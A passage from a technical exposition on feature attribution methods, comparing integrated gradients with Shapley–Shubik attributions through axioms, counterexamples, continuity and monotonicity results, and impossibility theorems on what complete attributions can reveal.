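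Affine scale invariance does exclude these paths. In the 2023 example, suppose someone measures the second feature in units half as large. The input becomes (1, 1) and the model becomes z₁z₂/2. Both exponents are now 1, so the attributions change from (0.4, 0.1) to (0.25, 0.25), although only the units changed.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated gradients is the only method that follows a single monotone path and satisfies both symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance. Changing the units and zero points of all features that differ from their baseline values can turn the baseline into zeros and the input into ones. The 2017 argument works in this case, so the path must be the diagonal. Converting back turns the diagonal into the straight line between the original baseline and input.

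### Why the first claim fails

Sundararajan and colleagues cited a theorem about cost sharing, published by Eric Friedman in 2004, for the first claim rather than proving it themselves. In Friedman's setting, the features are the demands of a project's participants and F is the total cost. The theorem assumes that zero demand costs nothing, that the cost function is smooth, and that cost never falls when demand rises. It applies only to methods that never assign negative shares.

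Lundstrom and colleagues point out that neural networks do not fit these assumptions. A class score can fall as a pixel brightens, and ReLU units create kinks. If the output is lower at the input than at the baseline, completeness requires at least one negative attribution.

Before testing the claim, they took it to mean that every method satisfying the four axioms is an average of monotone path methods. They included averages because an average of path methods satisfies the same four axioms as the methods it averages, and they specified monotone paths because Friedman's theorem concerns those.

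Their counterexample uses F = x₁·x₂ with the zero baseline and the input (1, 0). The path goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and finally to (1, 0):

- From (0, 0) to (0, 1), x₂ rises while x₁ is 0, so the output does not change.
- From (0, 1) to (1, 1), x₁ rises while x₂ is 1, and x₁ gets 1.
- From (1, 1) to (1, 0), x₂ falls while x₁ is 1, and x₂ gets −1.

The attributions are (1, −1), which add up to 0, the change in the output. The method satisfies all four axioms because it is a path method. On a monotone path, however, x₂ stays at 0 because it is 0 at both ends. All monotone paths therefore give (0, 0), and so do all averages of them.

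This path also violates Sensitivity(a), which is not one of the four axioms. For F = x₁·x₂ − x₁ at the same input, only x₁ changes and the output falls by 1, but the path gives attributions of (0, −1). Adding Sensitivity(a) as an axiom would rule out this path, but the claim would still not hold.

Lundstrom and colleagues describe another path that goes once around the edge of the rectangle between baseline and input and then takes the diagonal. Features with the same value at the baseline and the input stay fixed along the path, so Sensitivity(a) holds. The loop stretches with the rectangle, so affine scale invariance holds too. For F = x₁·x₂² at (1, 1) with the zero baseline, this path gives the attributions (−2/3, 5/3), although raising either feature never lowers the output. For the plain product x₁·x₂, going around n times in the opposite direction gives (0.5 + n, 0.5 − n), so the attributions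 can be arbitrarily large and still add up to 1.

The same loop refutes a 2020 claim by Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan that path methods are the only ones satisfying completeness, linearity, dummy and affine scale invariance. Sundararajan and Najmi had instead stated a theorem that reduces any method satisfying linearity and affine scale invariance to two cost-sharing problems. Lundstrom and colleagues refute this theorem with a method for one feature that reverses the sign of every attribution. It satisfies both axioms but gives a negative share when the output rises.

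### What non-decreasing positivity repairs

Friedman's theorem excluded such detours by forbidding negative shares. Lundstrom and colleagues exclude them with non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions if moving any feature towards its input value never lowers the output. They prove that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods.

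The main step of the proof is to add a linear function to the model so that the sum meets Friedman's assumptions. A smooth function has bounded slopes in the region between baseline and input, so adding a steep enough linear function produces a sum that never decreases, and Friedman's theorem applies to it. Completeness, dummy and linearity already determine the linear function's attributions, so subtracting them from the sum's attributions gives those of the original model. The result extends to networks with ReLU units wherever the attributions exist, provided that almost none of the averaged paths run along a kink.

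The axiom is hard to reject. In the counterexample, x₂ has the same value in the input and the baseline, and it gets an attribution of −1 only because the path detours through x₂ = 1. Non-monotone paths do have a practical use, however. When researchers extend integrated gradients to neurons inside a network, the pixel values change along a straight line, but a neuron's activation can rise and then fall, so the path through the hidden layer may not be monotone, as Lundstrom and colleagues note.

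Non-decreasing positivity rules out some methods but leaves many. For the product xy at (2, 1) with a zero baseline, it excludes the attributions (5, −3) but allows every split between (2, 0) and (0, 2). Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms is an average of path methods, with paths that may or may not be monotone.

### The Shapley–Shubik method

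The Shapley–Shubik method, which the 2017 paper discusses, is an average of monotone paths. It averages what each feature adds over all n! orders of switching the features to their input values, as in the earlier calculation for x₁·x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that it satisfies all the axioms in their theorem if averaging is allowed. It also satisfies affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity, so it meets all eight axioms that integrated gradients meets.

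Integrated gradients and Shapley–Shubik agree on products like x₁·x₂ but disagree on other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example F = min(x₁, x₂) with the zero baseline and the input (1, 3). On the straight line (t, 3t), x₁ is the smaller value, so integrated gradients gives (1, 0). With Shapley–Shubik, switching the first feature has no effect because the other is still 0, and switching the second raises the output to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives (½, ½).

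They write that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one of these results. The axioms do not favour either, and both can be defended. If the features are ingredients and the output is the amount of mixture they make, x₁ is in short supply, so a little more x₁ would yield more mixture and a little more x₂ would not. This supports (1, 0), although all the credit switches to x₂ as soon as x₂ drops below x₁. But there would be no mixture at all without x₂, which supports an equal split.

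For x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ with the zero baseline, Shapley–Shubik gives each feature half of the output, while integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive because it ignores the structure of the function. But it does reflect one aspect of that structure, since setting either feature to 0 makes the output 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues also raise two practical objections to Shapley–Shubik. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be ordered in 10,000! ways. Even a single order requires 10,000 runs of the network, far more than integrated gradients needs. The method also runs the network on mixtures of input and baseline that may be unlike anything in the training data.

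Sampling only some of the orders reduces the computation. According to Sarpong and Commey, the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled. The objection about unnatural inputs is stronger for images, because a dimmed photograph looks more natural than one with scattered black pixels. Both objections are reasons to prefer integrated gradients in practice, but neither shows that its attributions are more correct.

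### Axioms that single out integrated gradients

Shapley–Shubik also satisfies all eight axioms, so the axioms cannot uniquely identify integrated gradients without a further requirement. In a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four sets of requirements that each identify it uniquely.

| Requirements | Methods considered | What excludes Shapley–Shubik |
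|---|---|---|
| Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | Methods that use one monotone path | It averages several paths. |
| Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality | All methods with a baseline | Proportionality |
| Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | All methods with a baseline; models with ReLU units also need non-decreasing positivity | Symmetric monotonicity |
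| A rule for products of powers, continuity | All methods with a baseline, for very smooth (analytic) models | The rule for products of powers |

The first set singles out integrated gradients mainly by restricting methods to one path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify this restriction on the grounds that using a single path takes less computation than averaging over several. That is a good reason to use integrated gradients, but it does not make (1, 0) a better answer than (½, ½) in the example with the minimum.

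If a model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, proportionality requires each attribution to be proportional to the feature's value. For example, if investors pool their money and the return depends only on the total, each should receive a share proportional to their investment. Suppose the return is F = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), the part of the total above 2. For investments of 2 and 1, the return is 1. Integrated gradients attributes 2/3 to the first investment and 1/3 to the second, in proportion to their sizes. Shapley–Shubik attributes ½ to each, because neither investment alone exceeds 2.

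Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. Few models depend on a plain sum of their inputs, and adding a patient's age to their blood pressure makes no sense. But combined with affine scale invariance, the axiom also covers models that depend on a weighted sum, such as logistic regression. For these models, it requires each input's share to be proportional to its weight times its value, a product practitioners already calculate for linear models. Someone might accept this rule for logistic regression without realising that, together with the other axioms, it determines the attributions for every deep network where integrated gradients is defined.

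Symmetric monotonicity applies when the slope of model F in feature i is no greater than the slope of model G in feature j everywhere between the baseline and the input. Feature i's attribution in F, divided by the feature's change from baseline to input, must then be no greater than the same ratio for feature j in G. The axiom also requires that any feature that does not change get zero attribution.

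A weaker version, which compares the same feature in two models, is easy to accept, but every average of monotone path methods satisfies it. The comparison between different features singles out integrated gradients. In the investment example, the output has the same slope in both features everywhere, but Shapley–Shubik gives x₁ a quarter of a unit of credit for each unit invested and x₂ half a unit. People who think of importance as a rate of change will find this unfair, but people who think of it as what would be lost without a feature may not, since withdrawing either investment would reduce the payout to zero.

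The fourth set is the least persuasive because it assumes the answer integrated gradients gives. It requires a product of powers, measured from the baseline, to be divided in proportion to the exponents, as in the 100/101 split, so it will convince only those who already prefer 100/101 to one half. The continuity requirement then extends this rule to all analytic functions, since their Taylor series approximate them by sums of such products.

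Sarpong and Commey object that each of these results fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The first set assumes that the method uses a path, but the other three do not, and the straight line follows from the proof. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best attribution method exists. In their view, the additional axioms indicate the contexts where integrated gradients is preferable.

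### The claims in later work

Recent papers still repeat both original claims. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) cites the 2017 theorem as showing that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry for every function. *IG2* (2024) repeats the first claim when it introduces a new path method.

The forum post *Interpretability* also relies on Friedman's theorem, but it gives a separate argument for the straight line, based on consistency under a change of coordinates. A straight line stays straight under new axes that mix the old features, while a path that changes one feature at a time depends on the original axes. This argument is good for the layers inside a network, where the choice of axes may be arbitrary, but weaker for patient records, where age and height are separate quantities.

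Researchers keep proposing new paths. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) mentions paths through differently blurred versions of an image, paths that avoid steep gradients, and paths that emphasise the regions most relevant to the decision. It calls the path "not merely an implementation detail", because it determines which parts of the model's behaviour enter the explanation.

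All these path methods satisfy completeness, but a method whose path depends on the model can violate linearity. The proof of linearity uses the same path for two models and for their sum. If each model has its own path, the attributions for the two models need not add up to the attributions for their sum. *IG2* builds its path from the model's gradients and claims completeness, dummy, implementation invariance and symmetry, but not linearity. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) claims completeness without conditions, but linearity only under certain conditions on its causal graph and surrogate model.

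Salek and Enguehard's path also depends on the model, because it avoids regions where the output changes steeply. To justify it, they propose an axiom called No-Cancellation Completeness, which requires the absolute values of the attributions to add up to the absolute change in the output. They present a proof that a path method satisfies this axiom for a given model exactly when its path is the shortest under a measure of length based on the model's gradients.

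A linear model is a counterexample to this theorem. For F = 2x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1) with the zero baseline, the gradient is the same everywhere, so every path, including the shortest, gives the attributions (2, −1). Their absolute values add up to 3, but the output changes by only 1. Completeness, dummy and linearity together require (2, −1) even for methods that don't use paths, so any method that satisfies the new axiom for all models must violate at least one of those three.

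## Proofs that attributions can jump when the input barely moves

A photograph and a copy with one pixel slightly brighter look the same to a person, and a network usually gives them the same score. If the heatmaps for the two images differ sharply, a user cannot tell which heatmap to believe. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, start from the intuition that imperceptible changes to an input should not change its explanation.

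Lipschitz continuity makes this intuition precise. With the model and the baseline fixed, an attribution method A is Lipschitz continuous if some number K satisfies

‖A(x) − A(y)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y, where ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between them. As two inputs move closer together, their attributions must then converge too. If the attributions jump by a fixed amount however close the inputs are, no K is large enough.

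The six axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues listed in 2017 each constrain the attributions at a single input, so none of them concerns nearby inputs. Affine scale invariance relates two inputs, but it changes the model along with them.

### Equal outputs with opposite attributions

Lundstrom and colleagues proved that integrated gradients can fail to be Lipschitz continuous in networks with ReLU or max units. Their example is F = |x₁ − x₂|, which two ReLU units can compute as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The baseline here is zero. The inputs (1, 1.005) and (1, 0.995) are 0.01 apart, and both give an output of 0.005.

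On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1.005), x₂ is always the larger feature, so F = x₂ − x₁ and the slopes are −1 and 1. The attributions are

IG₁ = 1 × (−1) = −1

IG₂ = 1.005 × 1 = 1.005

On the line to (1, 0.995), x₁ is always larger and both slopes change sign, so the attributions are (1, −0.995). Lundstrom and colleagues' appendix mistakenly swaps the two signs for the first feature, but the jump is 2 either way. The jump stays at 2 as the inputs move closer together, so no K works.

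The model itself is stable, since its output never changes by more than about 1.41 times the change in the input. Lundstrom and colleagues expected attributions to be less sensitive for stable models than for sensitive ones, but this example is a counterexample.

Completeness allows the jump because it fixes only the sum of the attributions, and −1 and 1.005 almost cancel. Each attribution is about 200 times as large in magnitude as the output. A user might read the −1 as meaning that the first feature lowered the output by 1, but the output never exceeds 0.005 on the line.

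The change of sign is defensible because the signs match the slopes at the two inputs. At (1, 1.005), raising x₁ slightly narrows the gap between the features and lowers the output, while at (1, 0.995) it widens the gap and raises the output. But the slope at (1, 1.005) is only reliable for tiny changes. Raising x₁ from 1 to 1.02 increases the output from 0.005 to 0.015, despite the attribution of −1.

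Shapley–Shubik attributions, which average each feature's effect over the orders in which the features can be switched, do not jump here. At (1, 1.005), switching x₁ adds 1 if it goes first and subtracts 1 if it goes second, so its attribution is 0. The attributions are (0, 0.005) at this input and (0.005, 0) at the other input.

Lin and colleagues proved that this stability holds for any Lipschitz continuous model, meaning one whose output changes by at most a constant L times the change in the input. Each Shapley–Shubik attribution is a weighted average of differences between two outputs, and each of those outputs changes by at most L‖x − y‖ when the input moves from x to y. One attribution therefore changes by at most 2L‖x − y‖, and the vector of n attributions by at most 2L√n · ‖x − y‖. For GoogleNet's 150,528 inputs, 2√n is about 776, so the guarantee is loose, and Lin and colleagues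 call their bounds conservative. But it doesn't require the model's gradient to be Lipschitz continuous, as guarantees for gradient-based methods do.

The eight axioms cannot settle whether attributions are stable, because both methods satisfy them all and only integrated gradients jumps in this example.

### Why a smooth gradient prevents jumps

Lundstrom and colleagues also proved a positive result. Suppose feature i always lies between aᵢ and bᵢ, the slope of F in feature i is never larger than M in absolute value, and the gradient of F is Lipschitz continuous with constant L. Then the attribution of feature i is Lipschitz continuous with constant at most

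M + |bᵢ − aᵢ| · L/2

To prove this, write Sᵢ(x) for the average slope in feature i on the line from the baseline to x, so that IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · Sᵢ(x). For two inputs x and y,

IGᵢ(x) − IGᵢ(y) = (xᵢ − yᵢ) · Sᵢ(x) + (yᵢ − x'ᵢ) · (Sᵢ(x) − Sᵢ(y))

The product (xᵢ − yᵢ) · Sᵢ(x) is at most M‖x − y‖, because an average slope cannot exceed the largest slope. The remaining term depends on how much the average slopes along the two lines differ. Both lines start at the baseline, so their points at the same α are α‖x − y‖ apart, and the slopes there differ by at most αL‖x − y‖. The average of α between 0 and 1 is ½, so the average slopes differ by at most L‖x − y‖/2. Multiplying this by |yᵢ − x'ᵢ|, which is at most |bᵢ − aᵢ|, bounds the remaining term, and adding the two bounds gives the result.

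For the product x₁·x₂ with both features between 0 and 1, M and L are both 1 and the bound is 1.5. With a zero baseline, the first attribution is x₁x₂/2, which changes by at most about 0.71 times the distance between two inputs, so the bound holds but is not tight.

No such L exists for |x₁ − x₂|, because its slopes jump between −1 and 1 where the features are equal. Replacing each ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, which approaches ReLU(z) as β grows, smooths the model. The smoothed model has M = 1 and L = β. If both features lie between 0 and 2, the bound is 1 + β. The table shows the results at the two inputs from the example.

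| β | Attribution of x₁ at (1, 1.005) | Attribution of x₁ at (1, 0.995) | Largest change the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.012 | 0.012 | 0.11 |
| 100 | −0.124 | 0.124 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | −0.725 | 0.725 | 10.01 |
| 10,000 | −0.972 | 0.972 | 100.01 |
| ReLU | −1 | 1 | No limit |

With β = 10,000, the theorem applies and the attributions are continuous, but the first attribution still changes by 1.94 when the input moves by 0.01, which is as bad as a jump for a user. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that the attributions of softplus models converge to those of the ReLU network as β grows, provided almost none of the line from baseline to input lies on a kink. The first attribution converges to −1 on one side of the kink and 1 on the other, so the Lipschitz constant must grow without limit.

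Choosing an activation function with a gentle bend does not prevent this. Softplus with sharpness β is the same as ordinary softplus with its incoming weights multiplied by β and its outgoing weights divided by β, so training can produce a sharp bend by adjusting the weights.

Many recent image models have smooth activations. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists ViT-Base, DeiT3, EVA-02 and EfficientNet as models that meet its smoothness assumptions, while ResNet101 fails them at the kinks in its ReLU activations. The paper also notes that the exact Lipschitz constants of deep networks are intractable to compute, so a user of a smooth network knows that a constant exists but not how large it is. For ReLU networks, the paper removes the kinks by averaging the model's output over random noise added to the input. Its results then apply to the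 averaged model, which differs slightly from the one that made the prediction.

### When a kink causes a jump

Most kinks don't make attributions jump, because the line from the baseline to the input crosses them. For example, let F = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with the zero baseline. The gradient with respect to x₁ is 0 on the first half of the line to (1, 1) and 1 on the second half, so x₁ gets 0.5. If x₁ rises to 1.01, the line reaches the kink slightly earlier, at α = 0.4975, and the attribution rises to about 0.508. When the input itself crosses the kink, at x₁ + x₂ = 1, the plain gradient jumps from 0 to 1, but the attribution grows gradually from 0, because at first only a tiny part of the line lies beyond the kink.

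The kink in |x₁ − x₂| is different because it runs along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Tilting the path by any amount moves all of it except the baseline to one side of the kink, so the average slope jumps from −1 to 1 as the path crosses the kink.

In a ReLU network the kinks are made of flat pieces. A straight line can run along a flat piece only if the baseline lies on that piece or on its extension. Moving the baseline off the kink therefore removes the jump, although a small move may not help much:

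| Baseline | Attribution of x₁ at (1, 1.005) | Attribution of x₁ at (1, 0.995) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | 1 |
| (0.01, 0) | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.490 | 0.500 |

If the baseline is at distance d from a flat kink, moving the input from x to y shifts the crossing point α by at most ‖x − y‖/d. The kinks of a ReLU network consist of finitely many flat pieces, and almost every baseline lies off all the hyperplanes that contain them. The attributions for such a baseline are Lipschitz continuous, but the constant can be very large if a kink is close to the baseline.

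A ReLU network without biases is the worst case for a zero baseline, because all its kinks, when extended, pass through zero. Multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the value of every unit by α, so F(αx) = αF(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ shows that the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x. The slope is therefore constant along the whole line, and

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x)

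This is gradient × input, the method that integrated gradients was meant to improve on. Averaging the gradient along the line has no effect, so whenever the gradient jumps between neighbouring inputs, the attribution of feature i jumps by xᵢ times as much. But these networks do not have the flattening problem that motivated integrated gradients, because the output changes at a constant rate from the baseline to the input.

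The equality is not exact for most trained networks, because they have biases. Taimeskhanov and Garreau cite theoretical and experimental work showing that integrated gradients still behaves like gradient × input on deep ReLU networks.

### How raising a feature can lower its attribution

Attributions can also jump in a counterintuitive direction. For F = min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns all of the attribution to the smaller feature. Raising x₁ never lowers F. But when x₂ = 1, raising x₁ from 0.99 to 1.01 increases the output from 0.99 to 1 while reducing the attribution of x₁ from 0.99 to 0.

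Economists who study cost sharing call the missing property demand monotonicity. It means that a participant who asks for more should not pay less. Sundararajan and Najmi define it for models: if a model's output never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature's input value, with everything else fixed, must not lower its attribution. In credit scoring, for example, an extra missed payment should not lower the attribution to missed payments.

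The failure doesn't depend on a kink. Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, uses an example from the cost-sharing literature, F = x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂), which is smooth wherever both features are positive. With the zero baseline, integrated gradients gives

IG₁ = x₁x₂² / (x₁ + x₂)²

For a fixed x₂, this attribution to x₁ rises until x₁ equals x₂, then falls. Shapley–Shubik gives each feature half of the output, so its attribution to x₁ keeps rising.

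| x₁ (x₂ = 1) | Output | Integrated gradients, x₁ | Shapley–Shubik, x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

Chen traces the difference to the paths. Raising x₁ tilts the straight line used by integrated gradients toward points where x₁ is larger relative to x₂ and the output's slope in x₁ is smaller. Shapley–Shubik moves one feature at a time, so when x₁ rises, its new path contains the old one and adds a stretch on which the output cannot fall. An error in Sundararajan and Najmi's Shapley–Shubik attributions obscures this. For the minimum at (5, 1) they give 2.5 and −1.5, but both should be 0.5, because whichever feature is switched second adds the full 1.

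*Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1995) shows that no method satisfying dummy and additivity, a weaker form of linearity, can combine demand monotonicity with average cost pricing, the cost-sharing version of proportionality. Integrated gradients gives proportional shares, so raising a feature can lower its attribution. Any method that prevents this must give up proportionality, dummy or additivity.

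*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) calls demand monotonicity a unique feature of Shapley–Shubik, which is true only among the two methods it compares. In Friedman and Moulin's results, serial cost sharing also has the property, as do methods that average over the orders in which features are switched, with unequal weights on the orders.

Chen doubts that the failure always matters. In one of his examples, overdue payments raise the predicted risk of default, up to a ceiling of 0.3. Each payment more than two months late adds 0.2 and each less serious one adds 0.1, so one of each gives attributions of (0.2, 0.1). Two of each would exceed the ceiling, and Chen considers it reasonable to split the 0.3 equally, even though this lowers the attribution for the more serious kind to 0.15. The example is an argument against demand monotonicity, but it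 doesn't support integrated gradients, which with a zero baseline still gives (0.2, 0.1) for two of each.

Chen more usefully suggests taking the applicant's earlier record as the baseline to find out what an additional missed payment did. For the minimum of x₁ and x₂, the baseline (0.99, 1) and the input (1.01, 1) differ only in x₁, so x₁ gets the whole increase of 0.01. Chen also proves that integrated gradients satisfies a weaker property. If the model's output never falls as a feature rises, and the feature is at or above its baseline value, the feature's attribution cannot be negative. In the minimum example, the attribution can drop to 0 but no further.

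### Where the attributions do not exist

Integrated gradients may be undefined when the path from baseline to input runs exactly along a kink. This happens for max(x₁, x₂) on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and for |x₁ − x₂| at (1, 1), which lies between the two inputs whose attributions have opposite signs.

The 2017 proof of completeness does not account for such cases, and Lerma and Lucas point out that its conditions are too weak even for functions of one feature. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 at almost every point. Integrating the slope gives an attribution of 0, even though the function's value changes by 1.

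Their corrected theorem has two conditions:

- F is Lipschitz continuous, which excludes the staircase.
- F is differentiable at almost every point of the path, which excludes the maximum on the diagonal.

The output along the path is then a Lipschitz continuous function of α, so the chain rule proof works. ReLU networks always meet the condition on F, but whether they meet the condition on the path depends on the baseline and the input.

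Software returns numbers even when the integral does not exist. Deep learning libraries usually treat the slope of ReLU at 0 as 0. If a programmer writes max(x₁, x₂) as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, the computed attributions at (1, 1) are (0, 1). If the programmer writes it as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁, they are (1, 0). Implementation invariance does not rule out this disagreement, because it applies only where the attributions are defined, and here they are not.

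Such ties can arise in ordinary images. In a patch of uniform colour, neighbouring outputs of a convolutional layer are equal, and they stay equal at every brightness between a black baseline and the photograph. If these outputs feed into a max-pooling unit, which passes on the largest of several neighbouring values, the whole line can run along a kink. Slight noise in the patch then determines which pixels receive the attribution.

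Economists met the same problem earlier, because the cheapest way to produce something often changes abruptly with the quantity, which puts kinks in the cost function. *Cost sharing* (Haimanko, 2001) extends the Aumann–Shapley formula to piecewise linear cost functions and to a class of convex ones. Where the function has no slope, the method moves slightly off the line in a random direction, takes the slope there, and averages over directions. Haimanko proved that this method is the only one that satisfies five standard cost-sharing axioms on these functions. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), half of the directions make x₁ the larger feature, so the attributions are (½, ½). For |x₁ − x₂| at the same point they are (0, 0), but the first feature's attribution is still −1 for inputs on one side and 1 for inputs on the other.

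## Theorems on what complete attributions can tell a user

Completeness does not let a user conclude from a positive attribution that raising the feature would raise the output, or from an attribution of zero that the model ignores the feature. A model with a single feature shows this, because completeness fixes that feature's attribution at f(x) − f(x'), whatever the path.

The one-feature model f(t) = c·t(1 − t) outputs 0 at both the baseline 0 and the input 1, so the attribution is 0 for every c, but the slope at the input is −c. If c = 1,000, lowering the feature from 1 to 0.9 raises the output from 0 to 90. If c = −1,000, the same change lowers the output to −90, and if c = 0 it has no effect. Shapley–Shubik also gives 0 in all three cases because it is complete too. Moving the baseline to ½ changes the attribution to −c/4, so a user can compute c, but only if they already know that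 the model has this form.

### The user's question as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this loss of information can occur at almost any input. They consider a user who wants to know how the output depends on feature j when its value is within δ of xⱼ. The user has two possible behaviours in mind, g₀ and g₁. For example, the output might rise with the feature under g₀ and fall under g₁.

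The user looks at the attributions and then picks g₀ or g₁ by some rule, which may involve chance. Write h for the probability that the rule picks g₁. Two numbers describe how good the rule is:

- Specificity is the lowest value of 1 − h among all models that behave like g₀ near the input.
- Sensitivity is the lowest value of h among all models that behave like g₁ near the input.

A perfect rule scores 1 on both. A user who ignores the attributions and picks g₁ with a fixed probability τ has specificity 1 − τ and sensitivity τ. The main theorem is that for any complete and linear method, every rule satisfies

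specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no way of reading the attributions has a better worst-case guarantee than random guessing. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the 2017 axioms. It requires only that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients meets this requirement.

The theorem assumes that the baseline value of feature j lies outside the range the user asks about. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that follow g₀ or g₁ near the input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can compute such functions exactly.

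### How the proof works

The main step is to show that any behaviour near the input can occur together with any attribution. Suppose the model f depends only on feature j and equals g on a range around xⱼ, and the baseline value b lies below that range. Completeness requires the attribution to be g(xⱼ) − f(b), and f(b) can take any value because g fixes the output only within the range. The attribution is therefore φ if f follows a straight line from the lower edge of the range to the value g(xⱼ) − φ at b.

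The four models below have baseline 0 and input 1, and the user asks about values from 0.8 to 1.2.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope near the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5t − 2.5·ReLU(t − 0.8) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 − 1.5t + 2.5·ReLU(t − 0.8) | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 − t | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

For every attribution, there is a rising model and a falling model that both produce it. Any rule must pick g₁ with the same probability p for two models with the same attributions. If one model behaves like g₀ and the other like g₁, specificity is at most 1 − p and sensitivity is at most p, which proves the theorem.

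Knowing the output at the input wouldn't help, because it is 1 in every row. Adding more features wouldn't help either, because these models ignore them and their attributions are all zero. No slope in the table is steeper than 1.5, so the argument does not depend on extreme models. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the theorem still holds if the models must be Lipschitz continuous, and they extend it to groups of features.

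### When the plain gradient does better

The gradient at the input gives the slope that these attributions fail to reveal, and over a small enough range it predicts almost exactly how the output changes. A user can therefore tell from the gradient whether moving the feature by at most δ changes the output by more than δε or by at most δε/2, where ε is a chosen threshold. A complete method cannot guarantee an answer even for a tiny range, because its attributions still depend on the output at a distant baseline.

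Bilodeau and colleagues state the positive result for any class of models whose gradient exists at the input, but their proof chooses δ after fixing the model, and no single δ works for such a broad class. For any δ, a model can be flat within δ/2 of the input and steep beyond that, so its gradient at the input is 0, the same as a constant model's. The result holds if no model's slope changes by more than L per unit and δ is at most ε/(2L). Unless L is small compared with ε, complete methods still fail in this class, because it contains both constant models and steep enough versions of c·t(1 − t).

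### How often the sign is wrong

Since the theorem concerns the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often errors occur in a simple family of models, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where n is fixed at 2 or more and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They explain the input x = 1 and average the attributions over a distribution of baselines. They conclude that if the average nth power of the baselines lies between ½ and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of cases.

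If m is that average nth power, the attribution in their proof is a(1 − m) − 1, which is positive only if a exceeds 1/(1 − m), and 1/(1 − m) is greater than 2. The slope at the input is na − 1, which is positive when a exceeds 1/n, and 1/n is at most ½. So for every a between ½ and 2, the slope is positive and the attribution is negative. A normal variable falls in this interval with probability 0.286.

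The proof silently assumes that the baselines average to 0. A single baseline can't meet this condition and also have an nth power above ½, so the proof does not cover integrated gradients in its usual form. The rates for a single baseline follow from the same calculation with the correct average. For n = 2 they vary widely:

| Baseline | Share of models where the sign is wrong |
|---|---|
| −0.8 and 0.8, averaged | 31% |
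| −0.8 | 31% |
| 0 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 2% |

With the zero baseline, the share rises to 30% for n = 10 and approaches 34% as n grows. These percentages depend on the arbitrary choice of a normal distribution for a, but they show that wrong signs also occur in models that were not built for a proof, and that a baseline close to the input can make wrong signs rare.

### Tests on trained networks

Training might rarely produce models like those in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested real networks. They used five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone age) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained 20 test examples per network. They tested all numerical features in the tables and a sample of ten pixels in the images.

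To find the correct answers, they changed one feature at a time to 20 values, up to 10% of its range above or below the original. They then asked two questions:

- Recourse: is the average output higher when the feature goes up than when it goes down?
- Spurious features: does changing the feature make the output vary more than 80% of comparable changes do? A user could ask this about a watermark on an X-ray, which the model should ignore.

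They predicted "yes" to the recourse question if the attribution exceeded a threshold. For spurious features, they used the attribution's absolute value instead. They plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate at 40 thresholds.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, performed close to chance in almost every test. The zero baseline was generally worse than a baseline with every feature at its minimum. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, sometimes did much better than chance. On images, every method was close to chance.

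The formula explains part of the difference between the two baselines. For a linear model, the attribution of a feature with coefficient a is a(x − x'). In the tables, zero was the average value of each feature after rescaling, so with a zero baseline x − x' was negative for many examples, and their attributions had the opposite sign to a. With the minimum as the baseline, x − x' is never negative, so the attribution never has the opposite sign to a.

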